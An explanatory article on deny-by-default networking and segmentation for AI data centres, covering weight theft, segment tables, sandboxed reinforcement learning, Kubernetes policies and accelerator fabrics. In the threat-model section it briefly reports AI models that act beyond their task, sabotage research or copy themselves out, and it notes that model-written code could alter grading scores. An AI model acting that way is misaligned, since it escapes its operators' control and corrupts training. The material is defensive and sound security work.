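# Deny-by-default networks and segmentation for AI training and inference systems

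## What the network has to protect, and from whom

A deny-by-default network blocks every connection that nobody has approved. Segmentation divides a network into parts, called segments, and connections between segments must pass through an enforced boundary. A trained model is stored as a set of files that hold its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies these files can run it. An AI data centre that follows the deny-by-default rule therefore blocks outgoing connections from machines that hold weights, training data or code written by models, except on named paths that the operator inspects and logs.

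### One training job and one user request

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-239), divides an AI data centre into four zones, a scheme adapted from scientific supercomputing. The computing zone contains the machines that train and run models. The data storage zone keeps datasets and saved models. The access zone faces the outside world, and the management zone contains the systems administrators use to configure and monitor everything else. These zones group machines by function, and a zone becomes a segment only when something enforces its boundary. NIST invited comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. The draft is voluntary for private companies, though the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that the final version may appear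 in government contracts.

Suppose a researcher logs in through the access zone and submits a job to train a language model. A scheduler in the management zone assigns machines to the job. Much of the training data comes from outside, so a data transfer node, a gateway for bulk transfers, pulls it in and writes it to the storage zone. Machines in the computing zone then split the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. They also load software libraries, many of which are open source and were downloaded from the internet at some point.

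Training can use tens of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The chips have to exchange partial results constantly, so a very fast internal network, the accelerator fabric, connects them to work as one machine. At this scale hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failure can halt a run of several weeks. The job therefore frequently saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to the storage zone so that it can resume from them. Most of this traffic stays inside the building, but when training spans several sites, the chips also exchange results over long-distance links, where an attacker can try to intercept them.

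A user's question instead arrives at the AI gateway in the access zone, which can filter the prompt and enforce usage limits. The gateway then passes the prompt to an inference server, a machine in the computing zone that runs a trained model. The server may first look up documents in the storage zone or in a company database elsewhere. The answer returns through the gateway, and a record of the exchange often goes to the management zone. A model that works as an agent can also call outside services before it answers, or run code in a sandbox, a confined environment for untrusted programs.

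A training job needs to receive large transfers from outside but, once it is running, needs to send very little out. An inference system has to send a response to each user request. A single set of network rules that suits both will therefore be too loose for the training job.

### Assets and adversaries

Most accounts of what a thief would want put the weights first. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into a model, and a thief gets the benefit of all of it without paying for any. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The victim also loses the ability to monitor or restrict use of the stolen copy. The size of the weights helps the defender, because a leading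 model's files run to terabytes and are hard to move unnoticed.

Each checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training, so a long run leaves many potential targets in storage. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers can get around a defence. Protecting the final model therefore achieves little if recent checkpoints are left unprotected.

Training data is expensive to collect and may contain personal or licensed material, although much of it comes from public sources. It needs protection from tampering as well as theft, because an attacker who alters the data can alter the model. User data includes prompts, answers, uploaded documents and the logs of all three. Security logging therefore creates a second store of private material, which is another reason to protect the management zone.

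Research code and know-how are harder to contain. A model's design is tiny compared with its weights, and an engineer can memorize it and leave the building. A later RAND study found algorithmic insights spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, so network controls protect them much less than they protect the weights.

Outside attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence services. RAND counted 38 ways they might reach a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Insiders, including employees, contractors and administrators, already have some of the access that an outsider must work for. A criminal with a stolen password looks much like an insider.

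Attackers who compromise a software package don't have to break into the network, because the operator installs the package. Guo and Tomlinson cite torchtriton, a malicious package that posed in December 2022 as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Such code runs with the training job's permissions.

The newest adversary is a model that acts beyond its task, which may happen because its training was flawed or because somebody planted instructions in text it reads. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among the insiders, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct insider threat. Stealing data over the network requires a way out, whether the threat is a spy, a resentful engineer, a poisoned package or a misbehaving agent. Closing the ways out therefore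 works against all four, and the defender does not have to know which is at work.

How much protection a network needs depends on the attackers its operator expects to face. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort or pick targets opportunistically. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The levels are a useful common vocabulary, but the experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed about the lower levels and split over the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder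 a top-priority state operation.

### Deny by default

Inbound traffic enters a machine, segment or site, and outbound traffic (egress) leaves it. Traffic within the data centre, such as the exchange between accelerators, does not cross the outer border but may cross a boundary between segments. Firewalls commonly classify a connection as inbound or outbound by which side opened it, but data flows both ways once it is open. For example, a user's request to the gateway opens an inbound connection, and the answer leaves the site over that connection.

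A firewall is a device or program that checks traffic against a set of rules and either passes it or drops it. A typical rule names a source, a destination and a port, the number that identifies a particular service on the receiving machine. A proxy is a server that makes all outside connections for internal machines, so it can check and record what they send and fetch. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) includes both under control SC-7, "boundary protection". That control requires the operator to monitor traffic at the outer edge and at key internal points, and to put publicly reachable machines on their own subnetwork. For cloud services sold to the US government, FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* states explicitly that traffic may not flow unrestricted from public components to internal networks. In an AI data centre,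 the gateway is the obvious public component, and the machines behind it hold the weights.

Boundaries need a rule for connections that nobody foresaw. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called their rule "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser had made ten years earlier. Under this rule, a system should deny access unless specified conditions for permitting it are met. NIST's SC-7(5) applies the principle to inbound and outbound network traffic: "Deny network communications traffic by default and allow network communications traffic by exception." CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* lists the requirement in NIST's moderate and high baselines, the sets of controls for systems where a breach would do substantial damage.

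A deny-by-default boundary allows a connection only if it matches an entry on the allowlist, the list of permitted destinations or flows. Each entry should ideally have an owner, a purpose and an expiry date. A blocklist allows everything except what it names. For example, a training server might need to reach only the checkpoint store and an internal mirror of software packages. An allowlist with those two entries blocks all other connections, while a blocklist of 10,000 known malicious addresses still lets the server reach any address not on the list.

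| The server tries to reach | Blocklist of 10,000 addresses | Allowlist of two entries |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint store | Passes | Passes |
| A known malicious address | Blocked | Blocked |
| An attacker's machine, set up that morning | Passes | Blocked |
| A new package mirror that nobody has listed yet | Passes | Blocked, and the job may fail |

The third row shows the security argument for denying by default. Attackers can change addresses faster than anyone can list them, so even the longest blocklist is always out of date. The last row shows the drawback, since legitimate work stops until someone approves the new mirror. Saltzer and Schroeder saw an advantage even in this, because a mistake in a system of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a system of exclusions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed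 in normal use.

Their argument holds for forgotten entries but not for entries that are too generous. Nobody complains about an allowlist that permits every address of a large cloud provider, but it gives an attacker many addresses to use, so the quality of the entries matters as much as the default. The hardware also needs a safe default. Under SC-7(18), "fail secure", NIST requires that the failure of a firewall or router not leave the system open.

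Permitting a connection doesn't settle whether to trust the machine at the other end. Older designs tended to trust whatever was already inside the perimeter. Under zero trust, as NIST defines it, a user or device earns no implicit trust from its location on a network, and every access to a resource requires explicit authentication (proof of identity) and authorisation (a right to that resource). The training server in the example can reach the checkpoint store, but it must still prove its identity and may open only its own job's files. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust because firewalls alone often fail against insiders, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers. They are too optimistic, though, when they write that it prevents theft of the model even after an attacker has taken over one component. An attacker who takes over an inference server with a legitimate right to read the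 weights inherits that right and passes every check. A closed outbound path may then be the only thing that stops the weights from leaving the network, which is a good reason to use it alongside zero trust.

### What a boundary cannot stop

A firewall rule can check that traffic is going to an approved address, but not what the traffic is for. Suppose the allowlist includes an outside storage service that researchers use. An insider with a private account at the same service could send files there, and a rule that checks only the address would allow it. A proxy that also checks accounts and content reduces this risk, as does a limit on volume. Neither eliminates it, because any connection that allows useful work can also carry some data that should not leave.

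Physical theft bypasses the network, so no firewall rule can stop someone from walking out with a disk. RAND's list of attacks includes direct physical access to machines and the planting of portable devices, and it mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Guo and Tomlinson leave guards, buildings and power systems to a separate NIST effort, so an operator who followed their draft fully would still have to secure those. RAND states that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

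An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour without accessing its files. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends a model large numbers of questions, records the answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The questions arrive by the path built for customers, and the answers are the product those customers pay for, so a deny-by-default rule allows both. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries with their responses and screening prompts before they reach the model. RAND's SL3 benchmark adds a cap on the number of queries from one set of credentials, which slows an attacker with a single account but does much less against one with thousands.

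## Draw the segments and separate training from inference

An operator has to know which connections a workload needs before writing an allowlist. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), planning guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, divides the work into four phases, in which the operator picks the systems to segment, identifies their dependencies, chooses a policy, and tests it before enforcing it. CISA expects operators to repeat these phases for one application or workflow at a time, because converting a whole network at once is too hard.

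### From an inventory to a short list of flows

In an AI data centre, the inventory starts with workloads, such as collecting data, training, evaluation, serving customers, running model-written code and monitoring. For each workload, the operator records the data it reads and produces. EN 304 223 (2025), an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets that includes the dependencies and connections between them.

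People forget connections, so it helps to check their memory against recorded traffic. In a scenario from NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar*, zero-trust guidance for the US military, staff record traffic across all systems, map it and discover several connections that nobody approved. Recorded traffic can include an intruder's activity, so a flow should not be added to the allowlist merely because it was recorded. The recording will also miss rare work, such as restoring a backup. CISA suggests first running a new policy in a permissive mode, which flags violations but lets the traffic through. This catches some forgotten dependencies before blocking them would stop a job.

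The inventory should also record which machine starts each connection, because firewall rules usually depend on it. Suppose training machines may open connections to the store that holds the weights, but the store may not open any. An attacker who takes over the store then has to wait for a training machine to connect before they can try to attack it.

Next, the operator groups the workloads by sensitivity (what a thief would gain by copying everything on the machine) and exposure (who can send the machine input). Pretraining and fine-tuning can share a segment, since both handle unreleased weights and neither takes input directly from the public. Customer inference also handles valuable weights, but anyone with an account can send it text, so it needs its own segment.

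For example, a data centre might have six segments: data intake, training, weight store, inference, code execution and management. Each segment could open connections to the other five, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 directed pairs. The operator blocks all 30, then permits those that somebody can state a purpose for.

| Opened by | To | What moves | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data intake | Screened datasets, into training | Data owner, for each dataset |
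| Training | Weight store | Checkpoints, out when saving and back when resuming | Training lead, for each run |
| Inference | Weight store | A signed model, into inference | Two release approvers, for each model |
| Data intake | Inference | User feedback, into data intake for screening | Privacy officer, for each kind of feedback |
| Inference | Code execution | Commands out, results back | Security lead, for each tool |
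| Management | Each of the other five | Settings and updates out, logs back | Operations lead, for each change |

The management row covers five pairs, so the table permits ten in total and blocks the other 20. The weight store and the code execution segment open no connections, and training and inference can't connect directly to each other. Traffic with the outside world, such as users' requests and data downloads, needs separate rules. Management can reach every other segment, so protecting it is especially important.

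Even when two segments are allowed to connect, the access between them should be narrow. For example, the inference servers need to read one folder of approved models in the weight store, but they don't need to list the other folders or write anything.

### Why training and inference belong apart

Some published designs keep training and inference together. Guo and Tomlinson's four-zone design places both in the computing zone because both run on accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues also put them in the same protected subnetwork, the weight enclave, which includes every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights. Inference needs that access because it combines the user's input with the weights in operations such as matrix multiplication, which require full access to both, according to a paper on confidential inference from the AI company Anthropic.

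Separation therefore cannot keep weights off the machines that face users, but it can limit those machines to models the company has already decided to serve. An attacker who takes over an inference server may still steal a released model, which is a serious loss, but the unreleased checkpoints, private training data and training code are in a segment that the server cannot reach. The code matters because it contains research methods, and RAND estimates that algorithmic improvements roughly triple effective computing power every year. The code is also small enough to be copied out without exceeding a limit on outbound volume.

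Separation also protects the training process from tampering. If an inference server could write to training storage, an attacker who got in through the public service could alter the next model. ETSI requires dedicated environments for development and model tuning, kept separate by technical controls. It also restricts training data that is not based on public sources to the training and development environments.

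Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no publicly accessible components. Its models serve internal work, so outsiders cannot send prompts to the inference machines, and the main reason to separate those machines from training is much weaker. A company that sells access to its models accepts prompts from outsiders and should separate the two.

### A model going out and feedback coming back

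Promoting a model means moving it from training to public service. This is the most valuable cross-segment flow (an authorised transfer of data from one segment to another). Guo and Tomlinson want a person to give final approval, partly because weak controls can let an incorrect or unapproved model go live by accident.

In the six-segment example, the training run saves a candidate to the weight store and evaluators test it. The approvers then have to check that the file going live is the one that passed the tests, which they can do by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the contents changes it. ETSI requires developers who make model components available to others to release hashes so that recipients can check the components are authentic.

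A hash gives little protection if an attacker can replace both the file and its published hash. The approvers can address this by digitally signing the hash with a private key. Inference servers hold the matching public key and refuse to load a file without a valid signature. The private key has to stay outside the training segment, because otherwise an attacker who controls training can sign a doctored model. A valid signature proves only that the approvers accepted the file, so a model trained on poisoned data can still have one.

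User feedback travels the other way, from inference to training. Ratings, corrections and conversations can improve the next model, but attackers can also submit feedback designed to teach it something harmful. The example therefore sends feedback to data intake, where it is treated like a download from the internet. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all external data in a staging area physically separate from internal systems until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing anything the screening flags or cannot classify. ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to feedback.

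Screening will not catch everything. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries and treat reliable detection as an open research problem. The operator should therefore be able to find bad data later. For public training data, ETSI requires a record of where each item came from and asks for the date of collection, reasoning that poisoning is usually discovered after training, if at all. Keeping the same record for feedback would let an operator trace a bad batch to the accounts that sent it and the models trained on it.

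### Reinforcement learning runs inference inside training

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference much harder to separate. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The trainer then copies the new weights to the generators, the machines that run the model for the next round of attempts. On coding tasks the model also runs commands and edits files, so the loop includes training, inference and code execution.

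*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 coding-agent training runs in two weeks, or about 26,000 per run. No person can approve individual transfers at that rate, so the operator has to decide in advance where the boundary goes.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a trainer that sends new weights to the generators and receives completed attempts with their scores. When tools are used, commands and results also pass between the generators and the sandboxes. An operator can put a segment boundary between the generators and the sandboxes, put one between the trainer and the generators, or keep all three in one segment.

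**Leaving the training loop unsegmented.** *The Missing Half* (2026) found several open-source repositories for reinforcement learning on code that include no sandbox, and sandbox software that permits network access by default. Without a sandbox, code that the model wrote runs with the training job's permissions, which may include reading the weights and changing the scores.

**Cutting at the tools.** This cut keeps the trainer and generators together on a fast network and puts the sandboxes elsewhere. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a code sandbox that runs outside the group of accelerators allocated to training. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), a hub between the two network domains forwards a request only after receiving all of it, which reduced failed deliveries to zero in stress tests with large payloads. Commands, files and results cross the boundary, but the weights never do. In the six-segment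 table, this cut adds one permitted pair, from training to code execution, for a total of 11.

The direction of that pair depends on where the agent program runs. This is the software that requests the next step from the model and carries it out. Amazon runs it outside the sandbox and has it send commands in, so the sandbox can refuse all outgoing traffic except replies. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which an unmodified coding agent runs inside the sandbox and its requests go through a proxy to an inference server. This is convenient because developers can train with the same agent that customers will use. But the sandbox, which runs untrusted code, then has to open connections towards machines that hold weights. Amazon's arrangement is safer for sensitive models. An operator who needs the other one should let the sandbox reach only the proxy and put that rule where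 the agent cannot edit it, as LEGO-RL does with a privileged companion process.

Moving work out of the training machines can have benefits unrelated to security. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used to run its agent program beside the trainer. When the cluster interrupted a training job, the program stopped but its sandbox survived, and the system had to recover the attempt by replaying a log of commands and their results. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), the company moved the program to the sandbox infrastructure with its V4.1 model, so an interrupted job can reconnect and continue without the replay.

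Operators can still make mistakes when they put the network boundary at the tools. Amazon's earlier deployments blocked outbound traffic from some sandboxes but did not authenticate incoming calls, and in a live check an unrelated workload ran commands inside those sandboxes. Yan and colleagues note that such access to a grading sandbox could change the score, which determines what the model learns. Each sandbox now requires its own token, and a network rule admits calls only from the trainer's machines and the host. A table listing both directions of traffic for every pair of segments would have made the unprotected inbound direction easier to notice.

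Blocking traffic can also distort training. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference solutions, which should pass their tests, under different conditions. Eleven received a different verdict when the sandbox had no outbound access. A model trained on such tasks might lose points for correct code. Before training, Amazon therefore checks that each reference solution passes and that an empty answer fails under the actual job's network rules.

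**A boundary between the trainer and the generators** sits in the path of the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives figures for a mid-sized model that suggest the transfer can be quick enough over a fast link, though engineers often object that it takes too long. Sending 27 gigabytes of weights took 0.019 seconds over a direct link between accelerators. At 30 gigabytes per second, a plausible speed between machines, it would take about one second, while generating a round of attempts took about 11. Through a firewall that handles 10 gigabits per second, the same transfer would take about 22 seconds.

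Slow weight transfers matter most when updates are synchronous. *When Shards Fly* (2026) explains that both sides then pause until every generator has the complete new version, so the slowest destination sets the length of the pause. Other systems let generators continue with slightly old weights. *RollArt* (2025) found that a lag of one version gave a good balance between speed and stable training, which leaves some room for slower transfers across the boundary.

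The security objection is stronger than the one about speed. A rule that lets the whole model through every few seconds makes a limit on volume almost useless, because a theft looks much like an update. Sending only the changes allows a lower limit, but still leaves room for theft. SparseRL-Sync reduced the data in each update by a factor of up to about 100 without altering the training results, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) tested lossless updates of this kind over the public internet. At a hundredfold reduction, each update of the 27-gigabyte model would be 0.27 gigabytes. With an update every 12 seconds, a limit just high enough for the legitimate traffic would still let a thief send as much data as the full model contains in 20 minutes.

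How weights move from the trainer to the generators affects what the boundary between them can check. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that exports a snapshot of the weights, converts it to the format the generators expect and loads it. Software can verify a hash or an automatic signature on the snapshot, but the snapshot is one more copy to protect. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending weights directly from the trainer's accelerators to the generators', without passing through ordinary memory or storage. That avoids the extra copy, but it also bypasses the place where a host firewall would normally inspect traffic. *WeightBridge* (2026) lets operators choose between direct transfer and staging in memory.

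The trainer and the generators hold the same weights, so a boundary between them does little to prevent weight theft. It does protect the trainer's data and code if an attacker takes over a generator, which may justify it when the generators are at another site or belong to another company. When a single operator runs the machines and uses them only for reinforcement learning, the boundary at the tools protects more and takes less work.

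**Sharing machines and software.** When customer traffic falls at night, the idle serving machines could generate training attempts. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) mentions a system, ROSE, that uses serving accelerators this way. If the model is unreleased, this puts its new weights on machines that also serve the public, which the separation was supposed to prevent. Sharing software is less risky. The Laguna report describes one inference library that is used for customers, evaluations and reinforcement learning. An operator can run separate copies of the library in separate segments, although any flaw in it will exist in all of them.

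### Accounts, clusters, networks and sites

A logical boundary uses software to separate workloads on shared equipment, while a physical boundary puts them on different equipment. CISA advises operators to work out how an adversary could bypass a boundary before choosing how to build it. Each step from separate accounts toward separate sites reduces what the two sides of the boundary share and increases the cost.

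| Separation | What the two sides still share | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts on one cluster | Machines, control software, network | Equally sensitive work, where the main risk is a mistake |
| Separate clusters on one network | Switches and cables, often storage and logins | One side faces the public or runs untrusted code |
| Separate physical networks | Building, power, staff | A flaw in one switch or firewall could expose unreleased weights |
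| Separate sites | Staff, suppliers, and a link or courier | Attackers may enter the building, and little data has to cross |

Separate accounts take little effort to set up and are sometimes enough. DeepSeek uses some AI agents to build training tasks and others to attempt them, and gives the two groups different accounts. It also deletes the builders' leftover files so that the answers don't reach the agents attempting the tasks. Accounts offer much less protection against hostile code. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker may escape from a container or virtual machine to the host computer, and that uncleared accelerator memory can reveal one user's data to the next. Amazon's sandboxes share an operating-system kernel with other workloads on the same machine, and Yan and colleagues say they do not claim protection against a malicious workload there.

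Separate clusters cost money mainly because the operator can no longer move machines freely between training and inference. If customer inference needs 800 accelerators at midday and 300 at night, fixed clusters leave 500 idle overnight. The operator can move them to training each evening, but has to erase their memory and reload their software on every move, and a failure in that process would reconnect the segments. A company that serves the public should usually accept at least some idle capacity and keep the clusters fixed.

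The NIST control on partitioning that Thiergart and colleagues adopt lists several degrees of physical separation: separate racks in one room, separate rooms and separate locations. Training and public inference suit separate sites fairly well because promotions are rare. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes, and a courier could carry it on an encrypted disk instead. A reinforcement learning loop that exchanges weights every few seconds could not rely on a courier. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a version that exchanges training updates between sites once a day on physical media, but they call it speculative.

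### How separated segments get joined again

Many networks have one segment for each department. If a research department owns the web crawler, the training cluster and the researchers' test machines, this puts software that reads hostile web pages in the same segment as unreleased checkpoints. The most advanced form of segmentation that CISA describes follows an application's workflow instead of the network's physical layout. Its boundaries also stay in place when departments are reorganised.

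Shared storage can join two segments that have no direct connection. If inference servers can write to a folder that training machines read, an attacker on the public side can send files into training without making a connection that the firewall between the two would block. The weight store in the six-segment example carries this risk because both training and inference use it, and only its folder permissions keep the two apart.

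A shared identity service, which checks logins and issues credentials, is even more powerful. An attacker who controls it can issue valid credentials for every segment that relies on it, and the resulting connections look authorised. Training and inference should therefore have separate administrator accounts, and an inference administrator should not be able to reset a training administrator's password. Amazon similarly restricts its sandbox service's account, which can create and delete sandboxes but cannot create network policies. The sandboxes receive no account credentials for the cluster.

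The operator can find hidden connections of this kind by asking, for each shared service, what an attacker who controlled it could read or change in every segment. The operator then has to either list each flow this reveals in the table or remove it.

Labels can also be wrong. In another live check at Amazon, six sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access all reached the internet. Only a modified version of the software installed the block, and these sandboxes came from a version that didn't. The service now applies the label only when it also installs the blocking rules.

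## Enforce the segments inside the cluster

The segment table takes effect only when a device or program drops the traffic it forbids. Several layers of a cluster can do this, and they differ in what they can observe and who can turn them off.

### Where a rule can sit

| Enforcement point | What it can see | Who can switch it off | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch or router filter | Addresses and ports of packets that pass through it | Network administrators | A dead switch carries nothing, but a switch that has lost its filter usually passes everything |
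| Virtual network | Which virtual network a packet belongs to | Whoever configures the switches or network cards | A missing route stops traffic, and a mistaken one joins two networks |
| Host firewall | Addresses, ports and often the program or user | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine | The machine often starts with no rules |
| Kubernetes network policy | Workload labels, addresses and ports | Anyone who can edit policies, or an attacker who controls the machine | Traffic passes |
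| Network card with its own processor | Traffic that the card processes for the server | Whoever manages the card | Depends on the design, and can block everything |
| Fabric partition | The partition number on each packet | Whoever controls the fabric manager | Unsafe defaults can leave machines connected |

A host firewall is the most precise of these because it runs on the same server as the programs and can identify which one opened a connection. But an attacker who gains administrator rights on the server can delete its rules. A switch has less information about each connection, but that attacker can't change it from the server. The operator should enforce segment boundaries outside the server and use the host firewall for finer rules within a segment.

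Virtual networks let one set of switches carry several networks. The equipment marks each packet with a network number and keeps separate routes for each network, so a machine in one network has no path to another network unless an administrator adds one. Machines in the same virtual network can still reach each other freely.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system. It runs a firewall that the server housing it does not control. The chipmaker NVIDIA builds its Infra Controller, software for operating rented clusters, around these cards, and NVIDIA's *Overview* lists "The machine is untrustworthy" as a design principle. According to NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, the card keeps a separate routing table for each virtual network and can filter by address and port. When a server is between customers, or its configuration is unknown, the card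 holds it on an administrative network that carries no customer traffic. This is the "fail secure" behaviour that NIST asks for. The drawbacks are that each card is another computer to patch and protect, and that an attacker who takes over the software that configures the cards controls every boundary they enforce.

### A Kubernetes policy that denies by default

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers across many machines. It groups containers into pods, which each have a network address, and sorts pods into namespaces. Unless somebody writes a policy, every pod may open and accept any connection. This example closes a namespace called "training":

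```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-everything
  namespace: training
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

The empty selector matches every pod in the namespace. The last line covers both directions, and since the policy lists no permitted connections, it permits none. A training job would now fail at once. A second policy restores what the job needs:

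```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: run-42-needs
  namespace: training
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {job: run-42}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:                      # 1. workers accept each other
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {job: run-42}
  egress:
  - to:                        # 1. workers contact each other
    - podSelector:
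        matchLabels: {job: run-42}
  - to:                        # 2. name lookups
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  - to:                        # 3. weight store and data intake
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.20.0.10/32}
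    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.30.0.10/32}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
```

The first rule appears twice because a connection between two pods needs permission at both ends. The second allows the job's DNS lookups, which the blanket denial also blocked. The third opens the two flows allowed for training in the segment table, assuming both stores are outside the Kubernetes cluster. Replies to permitted connections pass automatically, so the job can read checkpoints back without another rule.

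A small mistake can make such a policy allow more traffic than intended. In the second rule, the two selectors form one entry, so a destination has to match both. A dash in front of the second selector would make them alternatives, and the rule would then allow traffic to port 53 on every pod in the system namespace.

The larger risk is that the policy isn't enforced. Kubernetes stores policies but leaves enforcement to a network plug-in, and Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that a policy has no effect without a plug-in that supports it. Kubernetes still accepts and lists the policy in that case. Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* describes a commercial product whose default plug-in, Flannel, did not support policies in clusters up to version 1.29. Before relying on a policy, an operator should try a connection it forbids and check that the connection is blocked.

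A suitable plug-in still leaves gaps. Kubernetes guarantees that a deny-all policy blocks TCP, UDP and SCTP, but plug-ins may differ in how they treat other protocols. A pod can start unprotected if it launches before the plug-in has processed a new policy. Policies can't block traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on. Most plug-ins also ignore policies for pods that share that machine's network address. Operators sometimes choose this mode for training jobs because it gives direct access to fast network cards.

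Policies can only add permissions, so one overly permissive policy anywhere in the namespace overrides the default denial for the pods it selects. Researchers who submit jobs should not be able to write policies or choose the labels that policies rely on. The policy interface can't log blocked connections, so any record of them has to come from the plug-in or another tool.

### Why accelerator fabrics resist inspection

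The first rule in the example covers the ordinary connections through which workers find each other and coordinate, but most of the data in a large training job travels by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy et al., 2025) explains how this works on Slingshot, a supercomputer network. A program first requests an endpoint from the operating system, and the driver checks whether the program may have one. After that, the program sends its transfers directly to the network card with no further authentication. The traffic also bypasses Linux's routing tables and the network namespaces that separate containers, so host firewalls and ordinary Kubernetes policies don't filter it.

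The main protection for an individual block of memory is a key, which the card issues when a program registers the block for remote access. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that anyone with a valid key and the right address can read the block without involving the other machine's processor, so theft with a leaked key could be fast and go undetected. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) cites a study, ReDMArk, that showed how weak authentication lets an attacker infer keys and hijack connections.

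Putting a firewall in the path is impractical because the cluster carries too much traffic. The cloud provider Oracle offers clusters of up to 131,072 accelerators with 400 gigabits per second at each port, or about 52 petabits per second in total. An inspection device that could examine one terabit per second would handle the traffic of only two and a half accelerators, so the full cluster would need about 52,000 devices. Inspection would also add delay. Oracle lists latency as low as two microseconds, and a device that added ten would make a two-microsecond trip take six times as long.

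*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a gap analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, assessed widely used security standards, including NIST's SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, for a data centre that has one owner and one tenant and is used only to train frontier models. Its main finding is that the standards were not designed for AI training. They assume that most dangerous traffic crosses the outer perimeter and that defenders can inspect it, whereas a training cluster moves enormous volumes of data internally, through fabrics that lack inspection and enforcement points. The standards also give too little attention to model checkpoints, and their monitoring methods may not work at the speed of the internal traffic.

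The Foundation recommends building on these standards by starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and writing an overlay, a supplement that documents where fabrics and management networks need substitute controls. Until an AI-specific standard exists, it says operators should treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, put the management plane in the most protected tier, and agree on names and response plans for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning. This is sensible, and Guo and Tomlinson similarly build on NIST's existing overlay for supercomputers. But the Foundation goes too far in saying that fabrics have no enforcement points, because switches can control which machines communicate even though nobody can read all the traffic between accelerators.

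Using that control means keeping the fabric closed. Oracle separates a front-end network, which reaches storage, other services and sometimes the internet, from a back-end network that carries RDMA between servers. A third network connects accelerators within one server or a few. If the back-end network has no link out of the building, stolen data has to leave through the front end, where a firewall or proxy can check it. Training across several sites requires back-end links between them, and those links need encryption and their own controls.

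### Partitions on the fabric

InfiniBand, a network type common in supercomputers, divides a fabric into partitions. Each packet carries a 16-bit key, in which 15 bits identify the partition and one marks full or limited membership. Two limited members can't communicate with each other. A central program, the subnet manager, assigns memberships. Both the network card and the neighbouring switch can drop packets with the wrong key, so the switch can still block them even if a customer has full control of a server.

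The subnet manager reaches every device through a default partition. Oracle makes all servers limited members of it, so they can use it to talk to the manager but not to each other. NVIDIA's InfiniBand guidelines tell operators to set limited membership explicitly. If they don't, the default partition can connect machines that every other partition keeps apart.

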